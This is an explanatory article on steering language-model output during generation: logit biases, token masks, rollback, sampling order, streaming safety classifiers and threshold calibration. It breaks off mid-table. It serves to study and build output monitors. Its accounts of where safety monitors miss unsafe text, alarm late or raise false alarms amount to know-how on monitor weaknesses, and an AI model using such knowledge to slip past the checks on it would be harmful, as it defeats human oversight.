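# Logit bias, token masking and rollback: correcting a language model while it writes

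## How a model chooses each token, and three places to step in

A large language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Other software can therefore intervene before the text is finished. It can make a particular token more or less likely, forbid it, or delete what the model has just written and generate again from an earlier point. Developers use these corrections, for instance, to keep a banned phrase out of a reply or to make an answer valid JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. All of these corrections depend on how the model picks each token.

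### From scores to a token

Tokens are words, parts of words or symbols drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. OpenAI warns developers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens. In its example, "time" with a space in front and "time" without one are separate tokens.

The prompt and everything generated so far make up the prefix. Given a prefix, the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is a raw score that can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If u(x) is the logit of token x, its probability is

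p(x) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a case with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The table gives their logits and the probabilities that follow at three temperatures.

| Candidate | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
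|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .59 | .44 | .35 |
| the | 0.9 | .32 | .33 | .30 |
| your | 0.1 | .07 | .15 | .20 |
| that | −0.5 | .02 | .08 | .15 |

The software divides every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the gaps between the logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, so the probabilities become more even. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" reaches .95.

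The next step is to pick one word from the column. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so the same prefix gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. This works well enough with four candidates, but with 128,000, the thousands of very unlikely tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability, so sampling eventually picks one of them.

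Sampling filters cut off that tail before the draw. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) defines the three common filters, which differ in where they cut. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, so a setting of 0.1 keeps those at least a tenth as likely. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

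### Why an early token commits the rest

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

with the prompt as a fixed starting point throughout. In the textbook example "all" has probability .44. Once "all" joins the prefix the model computes fresh logits, and "the" comes out at .77. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability .44 × .77, or about .34. Had the draw landed on "your" at the first step, every later factor would have come from a different prefix. No step in ordinary generation goes back to reconsider.

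Some tokens affect what follows more than others. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) goes through a single text position by position, samples 20 continuations at each, and labels a position a "forking token" when its continuations diverge by more than a set threshold. A choice between "her" and "his" can be enough to create a fork. Each added token also narrows what can sensibly follow, so the meaning becomes more settled as the text grows.

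It is hard to say how firmly a model settles on a line of reasoning early in an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports an experiment on multiple-choice exam answers written by a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-Distilled Llama-8B. The researchers kept the first 25 or 200 tokens of each answer and sampled a new ending. Accuracy dropped substantially in both cases, and they conclude that the model had already committed to a line of reasoning. Early commitment cannot fully explain the drop, because if the same sampler with the same settings writes both the old ending and the new, the two follow the same distribution and average accuracy should not change. Some other difference between the original and resampled answers, perhaps in selection or decoding, must account for part of the drop.

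### Three corrections and a detector

Suppose a developer wants to keep "all" out of the sentence above, at temperature 1.

A logit bias is a number that the software adds to a token's logit. Adding −1 to the logit of "all" lowers its probability from .44 to .23. The probabilities of the other three candidates rise proportionally, with "the" reaching .46.

A token mask sets the probability of specified tokens to zero at a given step, so the model cannot choose them. With "all" masked, the probabilities are .59 for "the", .26 for "your" and .15 for "that".

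Rollback removes text the model has already generated. Suppose the developer objects only to the phrase "all the", and the model has just produced it. The software deletes both tokens, returns to "So long and thanks for" (restoring any stored computation for that point) and generates again. A bias or a mask applied after "all" could have influenced the next word, but could not have removed "all" itself. However, the retry starts from the same prefix with the same probabilities, so about one retry in three will produce "all the" again unless something else changes.

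Deciding whether something is wrong is a separate step from these operations. It is done by a detector, which can be any check on unfinished text, such as a pattern match for a banned phrase, a parser, a software test or a second model trained to classify text. A fixed bias can run without one. A mask that enforces JSON gets its list of forbidden tokens from a parser, which uses the prefix to work out which tokens would be valid next. Rollback always needs a detector to flag the text before the software deletes it.

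Separating detection from correction makes failures easier to diagnose. If a banned phrase reaches the user because no check flagged it, improving the correction will not help. If a check flags the phrase but it returns after every rewind, the detector works and the correction is at fault.

### Where each one acts

An ordinary generation loop, with a place for each correction, runs as follows:

1. The model reads the prefix and outputs a logit for every token.
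2. Small programs called logits processors change the logits. Masks and biases act here.
3. The sampler applies temperature and filters, then draws a token.
4. The software appends the token to the prefix.
5. A detector, if there is one, checks the text so far. The loop then continues, stops at an end-of-text token, or rolls back.

The term in the second step comes from the programming interface that Hugging Face's *Controlling Language Model Generation with NVIDIA's LogitsProcessorZoo* (2024) describes. Developers can use this interface to run their own code after the model scores the possible tokens and before one is chosen. One processor in LogitsProcessorZoo adjusts the score of the end-of-text token to make answers shorter or longer. Another permits only the answer labels of a multiple-choice question.

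vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, documents its order in detail. It first applies any list of allowed tokens by setting every other logit to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero. Then come the exclusion of banned words, the logit bias, and penalties for repetition. Only after these does it divide by temperature, apply min-p, apply top-k and top-p, and draw. Because the mask comes before the bias, a bias of +100 on a forbidden token achieves nothing: minus infinity plus 100 is still minus infinity.

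With greedy decoding, the engine skips temperature and the filters but still applies the masks and biases, since those can change which token ranks first. By default, vLLM computes the log-probabilities it returns from the logits before any of these changes, so a developer can't use them to check whether a bias took effect.

### Why the order changes the result

At temperature 0.5, the effect of the earlier bias of −1 on "all" depends on when the software adds it. If it adds the bias before dividing the logits by the temperature, as vLLM does, the division doubles the bias, and the probability of "all" falls from .59 to .16. If it adds the bias after dividing, the probability falls only to .35. A bias tuned at one temperature therefore has a different strength at another, unless the software adds it after the division.

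The order of the filter and temperature steps also matters for top-p and min-p, because they use the probabilities, which temperature changes. It doesn't matter for top-k, because dividing the logits by the temperature never changes their ranking. With p set to 0.9, top-p keeps two of the four candidates at temperature 0.5, three at temperature 1 and all four at temperature 2. If the filter ran before the temperature step, it would keep three every time.

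*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens from a full vocabulary each filter let through when temperature was applied first. As temperature rose from 1 to 2, the median rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000 for top-p, and from 1 to 14 for min-p. llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on personal computers, avoids this growth by applying temperature last by default.

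To test whether the order alone caused the damage, Roush and colleagues had four models write long texts, selected the surviving tokens at temperature 1, and applied the higher temperature only within that set. With min-p and two newer filters, quality scores then stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 10 up to temperature 3, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 at that temperature in the usual order, where temperature is applied first. Top-p scores recovered only partly, because even at temperature 1 top-p keeps many unlikely tokens when the model is uncertain, so some bad candidates stay in the set.

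Most users will never see a collapse like that, because default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.7 and 1.0, swapping the order of temperature and filter changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the main group of models La Rosa tested. Those tests covered school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no bias or penalty applied.

The order in which a bias and a top-p filter are applied matters even at temperature 1, where dividing by temperature does nothing. In the four-word example, top-p at 0.9 drops "that" because the three more probable words already hold .92 of the probability. If the developer applies a bias of −1 to "all" before the filter, those three words hold only .89. The filter then needs a fourth word to reach .9, so it keeps "that", which now has a probability of .11. The developer meant only to make "all" less likely, but has also made it possible for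 the model to choose "that". Applying the bias after the filter would have left "that" out.

### What a correction should aim for

A constraint is a condition that the finished text must meet, such as being valid JSON or containing no banned phrase. The target distribution is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, with the probability of every output that breaks the constraint set to zero and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Acceptable outputs keep their relative odds, so an output that was twice as likely as another before rescaling is still twice as likely after it.

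KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a target P and an actual distribution Q, it is the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x. It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. If the whole output were the single word after "thanks for" and the constraint ruled out "all", the divergence would be 0 with the mask and 0.26 with the bias of −1, using natural logarithms.

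The mask's perfect score applies to the one-word case. Over a longer text, a mask can satisfy the constraint and still miss the target, because at each step it rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens without accounting for how likely each one is to lead to an acceptable ending.

### How this differs from prompting and retraining

A developer could also write an instruction in the prompt telling the model to avoid the word "all". The instruction becomes part of the prefix and shifts the logits at every later step, by amounts that nobody sets directly. Instructions can express requests that no list of tokens could capture, such as a gentler tone, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow them, since the sampler can still draw the unwanted word. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

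Retraining changes the model's weights, which also changes the logits for prompts the developer never considered. It requires example data and computing time, and undoing it requires restoring an earlier copy of the model. A bias, a mask or a rollback does not change the weights and lasts only as long as the software applies it.

These corrections require access to the generation loop, and for models behind a paid interface, the provider decides how much access to give. OpenAI accepts biases for individual tokens only on supported models. Someone running an open model through llama.cpp can set biases, supply a grammar that the output must follow, and reorder the samplers from the command line.

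## Deciding when to intervene on unfinished text

Checking half a reply is harder than checking a whole one, because the same opening can end well or badly. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) give two replies to a user who wants tips for an aspiring jewel thief. Both begin by disowning crime and continue "I can certainly provide some". One follows this with "advice" and turns into guidance for thieves, while the other follows it with "tips" and turns into a harmless introduction to appraising and collecting jewellery. A check at the word "some" has to give both replies the same verdict, so it can at most estimate the probability that the finished reply will be harmful.

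### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix, also called its survival probability, is the probability that the finished text will be acceptable if the model continues freely. A finished text has a value of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Before that, the value is the average of the possible values one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the next token is A with probability .9 or B with probability .1, and the value would be .85 after A and .35 after B. The current value is then .80. Drawing B lowers it to .35, even if B looks harmless on its own.

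The direct way to measure a value is to generate many continuations and count how many end well, but this is far too slow to do at every token of a live reply. Einbinder and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The training data came from 5,000 prompts, each with 16 or 24 sampled replies that Llama 3.1 8B labelled safe or unsafe.

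On HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, the probe's average risk score over the first quarter of a reply had an AUROC of .95, meaning that a random unsafe reply had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random safe one. The AUROC for the last quarter was barely higher, at .96. At a cut-off of 0.5, however, the first-quarter scores flagged only 70% of unsafe replies, and one in four flagged replies was safe. The scores were also poor estimates of the probability that a reply was unsafe, with an average calibration error of 13 to 16 percentage points.

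Value-filtered decoding uses this probe to create what is in effect a token mask, updated at every step. The software draws a token and estimates the value of the prefix with that token added. If the estimate is at least a threshold c, the software keeps the token. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does.

The threshold limits how many good replies the filter disturbs. Let p be the share of the model's own replies to a prompt that end safely. Among replies whose value ever falls below c, fewer than a fraction c end safely, by the definition of value, so more than 1 − c end badly. Only 1 − p of all replies end badly, so at most (1 − p)/(1 − c) of them can ever fall below c, and the safe ones among these make up less than c times that. Dividing by p gives the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs:

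false interventions ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p at .86, a threshold of .2 disturbs at most 4% of safe replies, and a threshold of .5 at most 16%.

This bound assumes the true value, but the probe only estimates it. The researchers therefore ran the probe over held-out safe replies, recorded the lowest estimate in each, and chose c so that at most a fixed share α of these minimums fell below it. The method works with any estimator, but a bad one gives some safe replies very low scores, which forces c down. The table gives the results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of replies were harmless without any filter.

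| Allowed share of safe replies disturbed (α) | Replies left unchanged | Judged harmless | Judged helpful | Replies in which no candidate passed at some step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 0.5% |
| .25 | 64% | 90% | 48% | 1.5% |
| .45 | 44% | 94% | 45% | 4.5% |
| .65 | 31% | 96% | 43% | 9.5% |
| .85 | 13% | 96% | 42% | 68% |

The filter did not improve safety under the strictest limit on false interventions. Safety began to improve when the filter was allowed to intervene on a quarter of the safe replies. The decline in helpfulness is small enough to be partly noise, since each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A bigger concern is that the same Llama model labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with that model rather than safer replies. The researchers checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and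 agreed with 91%. They also report cases where the filter did harm, including a safe reply about drug paraphernalia that became unsafe after the filter steered it.

### Kinds of detector

For many constraints, a simpler detector is better than a probe. Matching an exact pattern, such as a banned phrase, gives a definite answer, but only once the phrase is complete. The software can still keep the whole phrase from the user by holding back the piece of text that would complete it, as *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) discusses.

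A parser can reject text before it is finished. The fragment `{"age": 4` is not yet valid JSON but could become valid, while `{"age": ]` never can. A parser therefore separates fragments with zero value from those with some value, but it doesn't measure how likely a valid ending is or check whether the age is right. Software tests can check whether code does what it should, but only if the code runs. A half-written function fails every test because it is unfinished, so it makes sense to run tests at the end of a function or file.

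Detecting errors in meaning requires a model. The signal that needs no extra computation is the probability the generating model gave its own tokens. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared this signal with a separate model trained to score steps in mathematical solutions. When both were set to wrongly flag about 30% of correct solutions, the separate model caught over 90% of the wrong ones and the token probabilities caught about half.

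A judge can also score each candidate word before it enters the text. Ur Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate words from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. In the most effective scheme, the judge explains what is wrong with a low-scoring word and the generating model proposes a replacement. When GPT-4o-mini also generated the text, its average fairness score rose from 0.52 to 0.92 on 100 English fill-in-the-blank sentences. When it wrote 20 words of free text for each of ten prompts, the score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65.

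Choosing the best of eight candidates, without an explanation, worked much less well. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the English sentences only to 0.57 and lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.56 to 0.52, because small models kept proposing nearly the same word. Small models also lost fluency in free text, where one of Llama's scores fell to 0.14. GPT-4o-mini both steered the text and graded the final version, and no human rated any of it, so the gains mainly show that the text came to meet GPT-4o-mini's criteria.

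### Classifiers for streamed text

A classifier that works well on finished replies can fail badly on unfinished ones. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several safety classifiers on replies that included the model's reasoning. Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had an F1 score of 95.3 out of 100 on finished replies. F1 combines the share of unsafe replies caught with the share of flags that are right. When run after every sentence, the same classifier flagged 45% of safe replies at some point. The version that Qwen built for streaming flagged 13% of safe replies, but it caught only 37% of unsafe ones within two sentences, compared with 52% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen.

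Yu and colleagues trained a classifier, SentGuard, on partial replies. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. One of the five sets comes from the same collection as its training data. SentGuard also had the highest detection rate within two sentences on the other four, though on two of them it led by only about one percentage point.

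Training such a classifier requires a label for each token, but most data sets label only whole replies. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, generated the missing labels for the streaming version of Qwen's classifier. They took each prefix of an unsafe reply, had several models continue it, and marked the prefix if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial (a value of .15 or less). The mark counted only if a second model also classified the text so far as unsafe. This second condition trains the classifier to detect harm already in the text rather than predict harm to come.

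In 813 replies where people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the classifier's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. On replies that included reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. On average, it was around two points less accurate than the full-text version.

In *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 unsafe replies, and the same streaming classifier often flagged the reply before that token. The paper considers these flags too early and attributes them to trigger words. Both findings can be true, since a flag can be in the right sentence but still precede the harmful words. Because all 300 replies contained unsafe text, an early flag might also have been a correct prediction. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring false alarms on safe replies. Early detection figures need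 the same caution. *PGuard* (2026) reports that 86.3% of the unsafe replies its classifier detected were flagged within the first 10% of the text, but this excludes the unsafe replies it missed and the safe ones it stopped.

A detector can score well on standard accuracy measures without giving early warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They trained probes to raise an alarm before the loop starts and set the thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy validation replies triggered one. On the model Apertus 8B, AUROC stayed above .96 whichever layer of the network the probe read. But in the last 256 tokens before the loop, the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of tokens as the probe at the worst. A rule that fired only when a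 reply hit the length limit also scored almost perfectly on AUROC, though it could give no early warning. The selected probes typically gave 137 to 232 tokens' warning on Apertus and Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral 7B the typical first alarm came after the loop had begun.

### How often to check

Every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the checks are independent, n checks interrupt 1 − 0.99ⁿ of harmless outputs. That is 22% for 25 checks and 80% for a 160-token reply checked at every token. Keeping the total to 5% over 25 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per check.

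Successive checks are rarely independent, because each covers almost the same text as the last. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless output, 25 checks produce an average of 0.25 false flags per output, whether or not the checks are independent. The share of harmless outputs interrupted is 0.25 divided by the average number of flags in an interrupted output. That share is 5% if each interrupted output has a single run of five flags, and 1% if all 25 checks always give the same result. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the average length of these runs to distinguish passing noise from systematic error.

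Correlation between errors also weakens the common remedy of waiting for several flags in a row before intervening. Qwen's streaming classifier requires two. If each check independently had a 1% chance of flagging harmless text, two consecutive flags would occur in only about 0.24% of harmless outputs over 25 checks. But if the errors came in runs of five, requiring two flags would prevent almost no false alarms.

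Repeated testing can cause too many false alarms even when the checks overlap. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that evaluate language models, applied a test with a nominal 5% error rate to a moving window at each new observation. The test raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged data streams in one data set and 75% in another.

A better approach, used by Einbinder and colleagues, is to set the threshold for the whole output from the start. Schirmer and colleagues applied it to a safety score that falls as text looks worse, raising an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold. To allow false alarms on 5% of safe outputs, with 99 safe examples for calibration, they would pick the highest threshold that flags no more than four of the examples. Correlation between checks needs no separate treatment, because each example already includes all its checks. The 5% is an average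 over possible calibration sets, and it holds only if the texts in use resemble the examples. It also covers only a single pass through the output, because each retry after a rollback adds more checks and more chances of error.

On mathematics problems, this single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate statistical tests caught more wrong solutions, but much later. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. The monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs in one data set when it used a classifier trained for token-level harm, but fewer than 80% in another when it used a general safety classifier.

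Checking less often saves time but lets more bad text through before an alarm. Yu and colleagues calculated the delay for an average reply of 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks that each take 36 milliseconds to check. Pausing generation for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Their system instead checks one chunk while the model writes the next, and keeps unchecked text in a buffer that the user can't see. That added 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second.

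### Every step, or only after an alarm

Some corrections act at every step, whatever the text looks like. Controlled decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the estimated value after that token and λ sets the strength, and then rescales the probabilities. It has no alarm threshold that could be set badly, but it also alters replies that would have been fine. Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with controlled decoding and other methods, all of which changed every reply.

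Constant reweighting also passes errors in the estimate into the output. With λ at 10, overestimating a token's value by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 2.7. With a threshold, an error has no effect unless it moves a value across the threshold, though the method loses this advantage when many values lie close to c. Einbinder and colleagues tested the estimates without added noise and with random noise at four strengths. On three data sets, the filter produced more harmless replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, though several were close.

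Correcting at every step makes sense when a rule can identify a fault at the next token, such as a bracket that would break JSON, because the rule raises no false alarms. If the fault is one of meaning and affects a few outputs in a hundred, intervening only after an alarm leaves most text unchanged. CARE, a system that Zhao and colleagues combined with their streaming classifier, rewinds only after a flag.

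A quick first check can also decide when to run a more demanding one. This saves computation only if the first check uses less than it avoids. Ur Raheem had the generating model answer yes or no to whether each new word could reinforce a stereotype, and ran the full correction only after a yes. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for 13% of words. When the correction was to choose among three candidates, judge calls per word fell from 1.65 to 0.19. With the explain-and-replace scheme, judge calls per word fell from 1.15 to 0.51, but calls to the generating model rose from 1.08 to 2.21, so the total increased.

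### Signs of a badly set threshold

A check that flags almost every word is too sensitive. The same yes-or-no question flagged 95.5% of the words written by Gemma 3, a small Google model, so the software ran the full correction on nearly every word in addition to the first check. In value-filtered decoding, the filter is too strict when no candidate passes. This happened in 68% of replies at the most aggressive setting in the table, where harmlessness was no better than at the setting before it.

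An alarm that is too lax is harder to notice because nothing visibly breaks. The filter's results at α = .05 are typical, with most replies unchanged and no safer than before. Another sign is that alarms mostly come after the fault has begun, although the detector may be the cause, as with the Mistral probes. A false-alarm rate well above the calibrated rate on new harmless text suggests that the calibration examples no longer resemble actual use.

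A detector's threshold can be reasonable even when a high proportion of its alarms are false. Suppose 3% of outputs are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, it correctly flags 27 and wrongly flags about 49, so nearly two in three alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the correction does to good text. Regenerating one harmless sentence causes a short delay, but cutting off the reply leaves the user without the answer.

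## Making tokens more or less likely with a logit bias

A logit bias is the mildest of the three corrections because it neither removes a token from the vocabulary nor deletes any text. Its size is hard to choose because the same value can nearly eliminate one token and barely affect another. A fixed bias also applies at every step of a reply, including the many where nothing is wrong.

### What a bias does to a probability

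Adding b to a token's logit u multiplies its weight in the softmax, exp(u), by e^b and leaves every other weight unchanged. If the token's probability was p, it now has a weight of p·e^b against 1 − p for everything else, so its new probability is

p′ = p·e^b / (1 − p + p·e^b).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b, whatever its probability p. A bias of −2 multiplies the odds by 0.135. A token with a probability of .20 has odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.034, a probability of .033. A token with a probability of .99 has odds of 99, which fall to 13.4, still a probability of .93.

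| Original probability | b = −1 | b = −2 | b = −5 | b = +2 | b = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .001 | .0004 | .0001 | .000007 | .007 | .13 |
| .20 | .084 | .033 | .0017 | .65 | .97 |
| .50 | .27 | .12 | .0067 | .88 | .993 |
| .99 | .97 | .93 | .40 | .999 | .9999 |

The bottom row shows why a moderate negative bias can fail to remove a word that a developer doesn't want. If the model gives the word a probability of .99 at some point, the word still appears there in two replies out of five with a bias of −5.

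These figures are for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of T, a bias of b multiplies the odds by e^(b/T) if the software adds the bias before dividing by the temperature.

With greedy decoding, a negative bias on the most likely token changes nothing until its size exceeds the gap between that token's logit and the next highest. Beyond that point, the decoder always picks the other token. A token with a probability of .99 has a logit at least 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99) above any other, so a bias of −2 would never stop it from being chosen.

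### Small probabilities add up over a text

The table describes a single step, but readers see whole replies. If a token has probability p at each of n steps, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a probability of .001 at each of 500 steps, that chance is 39%. A bias of −2 cuts the probability per step to about .000135 and the chance that the token appears in the reply to 6.5%.

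Reducing the word's chance of appearing to 1% takes a bias of about −3.9. In a text of 5,000 tokens, the same word would be almost certain to appear without a bias, and reducing its chance to 1% takes about −6.2. Each tenfold increase in length requires lowering the bias by roughly another 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A bias that works on short chat replies can therefore fail on long reports, even with the same model and word.

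The effect of a bias also depends on how the word's probability is distributed over the text. Suppose a word has a 99% chance of appearing somewhere in 500 tokens. If that chance is spread evenly over the steps, a bias of −2 lowers it to 47%. If it all sits at one step, where almost no other word fits, the same bias lowers it only to 93%. Counting how often the word appears in finished replies can't distinguish these cases.

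A developer should therefore set the strength from the token's probabilities at individual steps. One way is to sample replies without a bias and record the token's probability at every step, including those where the model picked another token. Applying the formula to each recorded value roughly estimates the effect of any bias, without generating new text for each setting. The estimate is rough because changing one token changes the prefix for all later ones, so the developer still needs to check the chosen setting on fresh replies.

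Positive biases add up in the same way, and the result is easy to notice. OpenAI gives an example that encourages the word "microwave" with a bias of +5, and suggests a smaller value if the model repeats it too often. With that bias, a token that had a probability of .001 at every step would now have .13, and would appear about 65 times in 500 tokens. The developer wanted the word once, after "use a", but the bias continues to apply for the rest of the reply.

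### Why one fixed bias is blunt

The right correction for a token depends on what comes before it. A developer who wants to keep guns out of a children's assistant might put a negative bias on "shoot". The same bias would also interfere with advice on pruning a shoot from a tomato plant.

To sample from the target distribution one token at a time, the software must multiply each token's probability by V, the survival probability of the prefix with that token added, and then rescale. Multiplying a probability by V is the same as adding log V to the logit, so the ideal bias is log V. If a token leaves no chance of an acceptable ending, V is 0 and the ideal bias is minus infinity, which is a mask.

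In the earlier example, token A had a probability of .9 and led to a value of .85, while B had a probability of .1 and led to .35. The ideal biases are −0.16 for A and −1.05 for B. Only the gap of 0.89 matters, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The correction lowers B's probability from .10 to .044. After some other prefix, B might be as safe as A, and the right gap would be zero. A single bias with a compromise gap of 0.45 would lower B's probability too little after the first prefix and needlessly after the second.

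### Learning the best single vector

Even so, some corrections might be similar enough across contexts for one set of biases to help. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learn such a set from a model's own outputs. Each token in the vocabulary has its own bias, which stays the same at every step and for every prompt. The method needs the model's outputs, a reward for each one and the token probabilities, but no access to the weights.

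They start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which is to find the distribution q over outputs that maximises

average reward under q − τ × KL(q ‖ p₀),

where p₀ is the original model and τ sets the price of moving away from it. The best q multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, and rescales. This is the bias formula again, applied to whole outputs. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a τ of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e² and raises the rate to 76%.

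Sampling from that distribution token by token requires a quantity Z for each candidate. Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over everything the original model might write after that candidate, and the ideal bias is log Z. In their accuracy experiments, Cohen and colleagues set the reward r to 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. Then exp(r/τ) is 1 or 0 whatever the value of τ, so Z is the survival probability and the objective leads to exactly the target distribution.

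A single vector δ can reproduce this ideal only if

log Z(prefix, token) = δ(token) + c(prefix)

for every prefix the model can reach. The term c can take any value, because it raises all the logits equally and softmax cancels it. In other words, some prefixes may be much more promising than others, as long as the ratios between the candidates' values stay the same. If A and B lead to values of .85 and .35 after one prefix and .34 and .14 after another, one vector fits both. If the second pair were .14 and .34, no single vector could.

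Since real text never meets this condition exactly, the method estimates an average Z for each token. The researchers sample outputs from the original model, score them and pick random positions in each. For a given token y, the estimate is

Ẑ(y) = average over all picked positions of [1 if the token there is y, otherwise 0] × exp(r/τ) / p(y | prefix).

Dividing by the token's probability corrects for how rarely the model samples it. A token with a probability of .01 appears about once in a hundred opportunities, so each appearance gets a weight of 100. On average, the result equals what Z would be if someone inserted y at a random position and let the model continue.

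The bias is then log(α + Ẑ(y)), shifted so that the values average zero over the vocabulary. The small constant α keeps the logarithm finite and limits the influence of weak evidence. The researchers choose α by trying several values on validation problems, which takes little compute because they reuse the same sampled outputs for every value.

The estimates are unreliable for rare tokens. If a very unlikely token happens to appear once in a correct answer, it can get a large estimate. A token that never appears at a picked position has an estimate of zero and gets the lowest bias, even if it would have been useful. Collecting more samples helps, and the researchers used 64 outputs for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 128 positions in each output.

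### An error that grows with length

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a fixed vector improves the average reward:

gain ≥ (V₀/R) × (1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8).

Here rewards range from 0 to R, V₀ is the variance of the reward among the model's answers to the same prompt (averaged over prompts), and T is the length in tokens. ε is the largest distance, at any prefix, between the ideal biases and the fixed ones after allowing for the constant c. The positive term reflects what the ideal correction would gain. It is zero if all the model's answers to a given prompt earn the same reward, because no answer is then better than another. The negative term is the loss from using the same bias vector at every prefix. Small mismatches accumulate at each step, and this term doubles when the text is four times as long.

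The bound guarantees a gain only under demanding conditions. If the reward is 0 or 1 and a model answers each problem correctly 30% of the time, the variance is .21, so the positive term can't exceed .21. At 1,024 tokens, √(T/8) is 11.3, and the distance ε would have to be below about .019 to guarantee any gain. A real model is very unlikely to meet this condition, because ε combines the errors on all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The proof also requires rewards between 0 and R, while the accuracy experiments used minus infinity for wrong answers. The bound explains why long outputs are harder to correct with a fixed vector, but experiments are needed to find out whether the method works at all.

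### What the learned biases achieved

The researchers measured accuracy using Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding. On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, the learned bias raised the score from 30.3% to 33.1%, and the 95% confidence intervals narrowly avoid overlapping. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the gain from 33.9% was within the margin of error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this was a change from 10 to 13 correct answers out of only 45.

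The researchers also sorted the vocabulary into 32 groups of similar tokens, with one bias per group. The results were close to the original model's, which suggests that the useful adjustments are specific to particular tokens. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trained about ten million added parameters in this case, did better than the learned bias.

Comparing each token's probability with and without the bias, on text the biased model wrote, shows what the vector learned. Of the 5,739 different tokens in that text, the bias made 137 more likely on average and 5,602 less likely. The tokens it raised most included the end-of-text token and " Problem", which the software treats as a signal to stop. Those it lowered most included " Question", " Examples" and " Lesson", which tend to appear when the model finishes an answer and starts writing another exercise. Much of the improvement may therefore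 come from ending answers cleanly, since a fixed vector cannot supply the right calculation for a particular problem.

In a second experiment, the reward was higher for shorter outputs, with the explicit aim of making the model stop sooner. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on MATH.

| Model | Original | Learned bias | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
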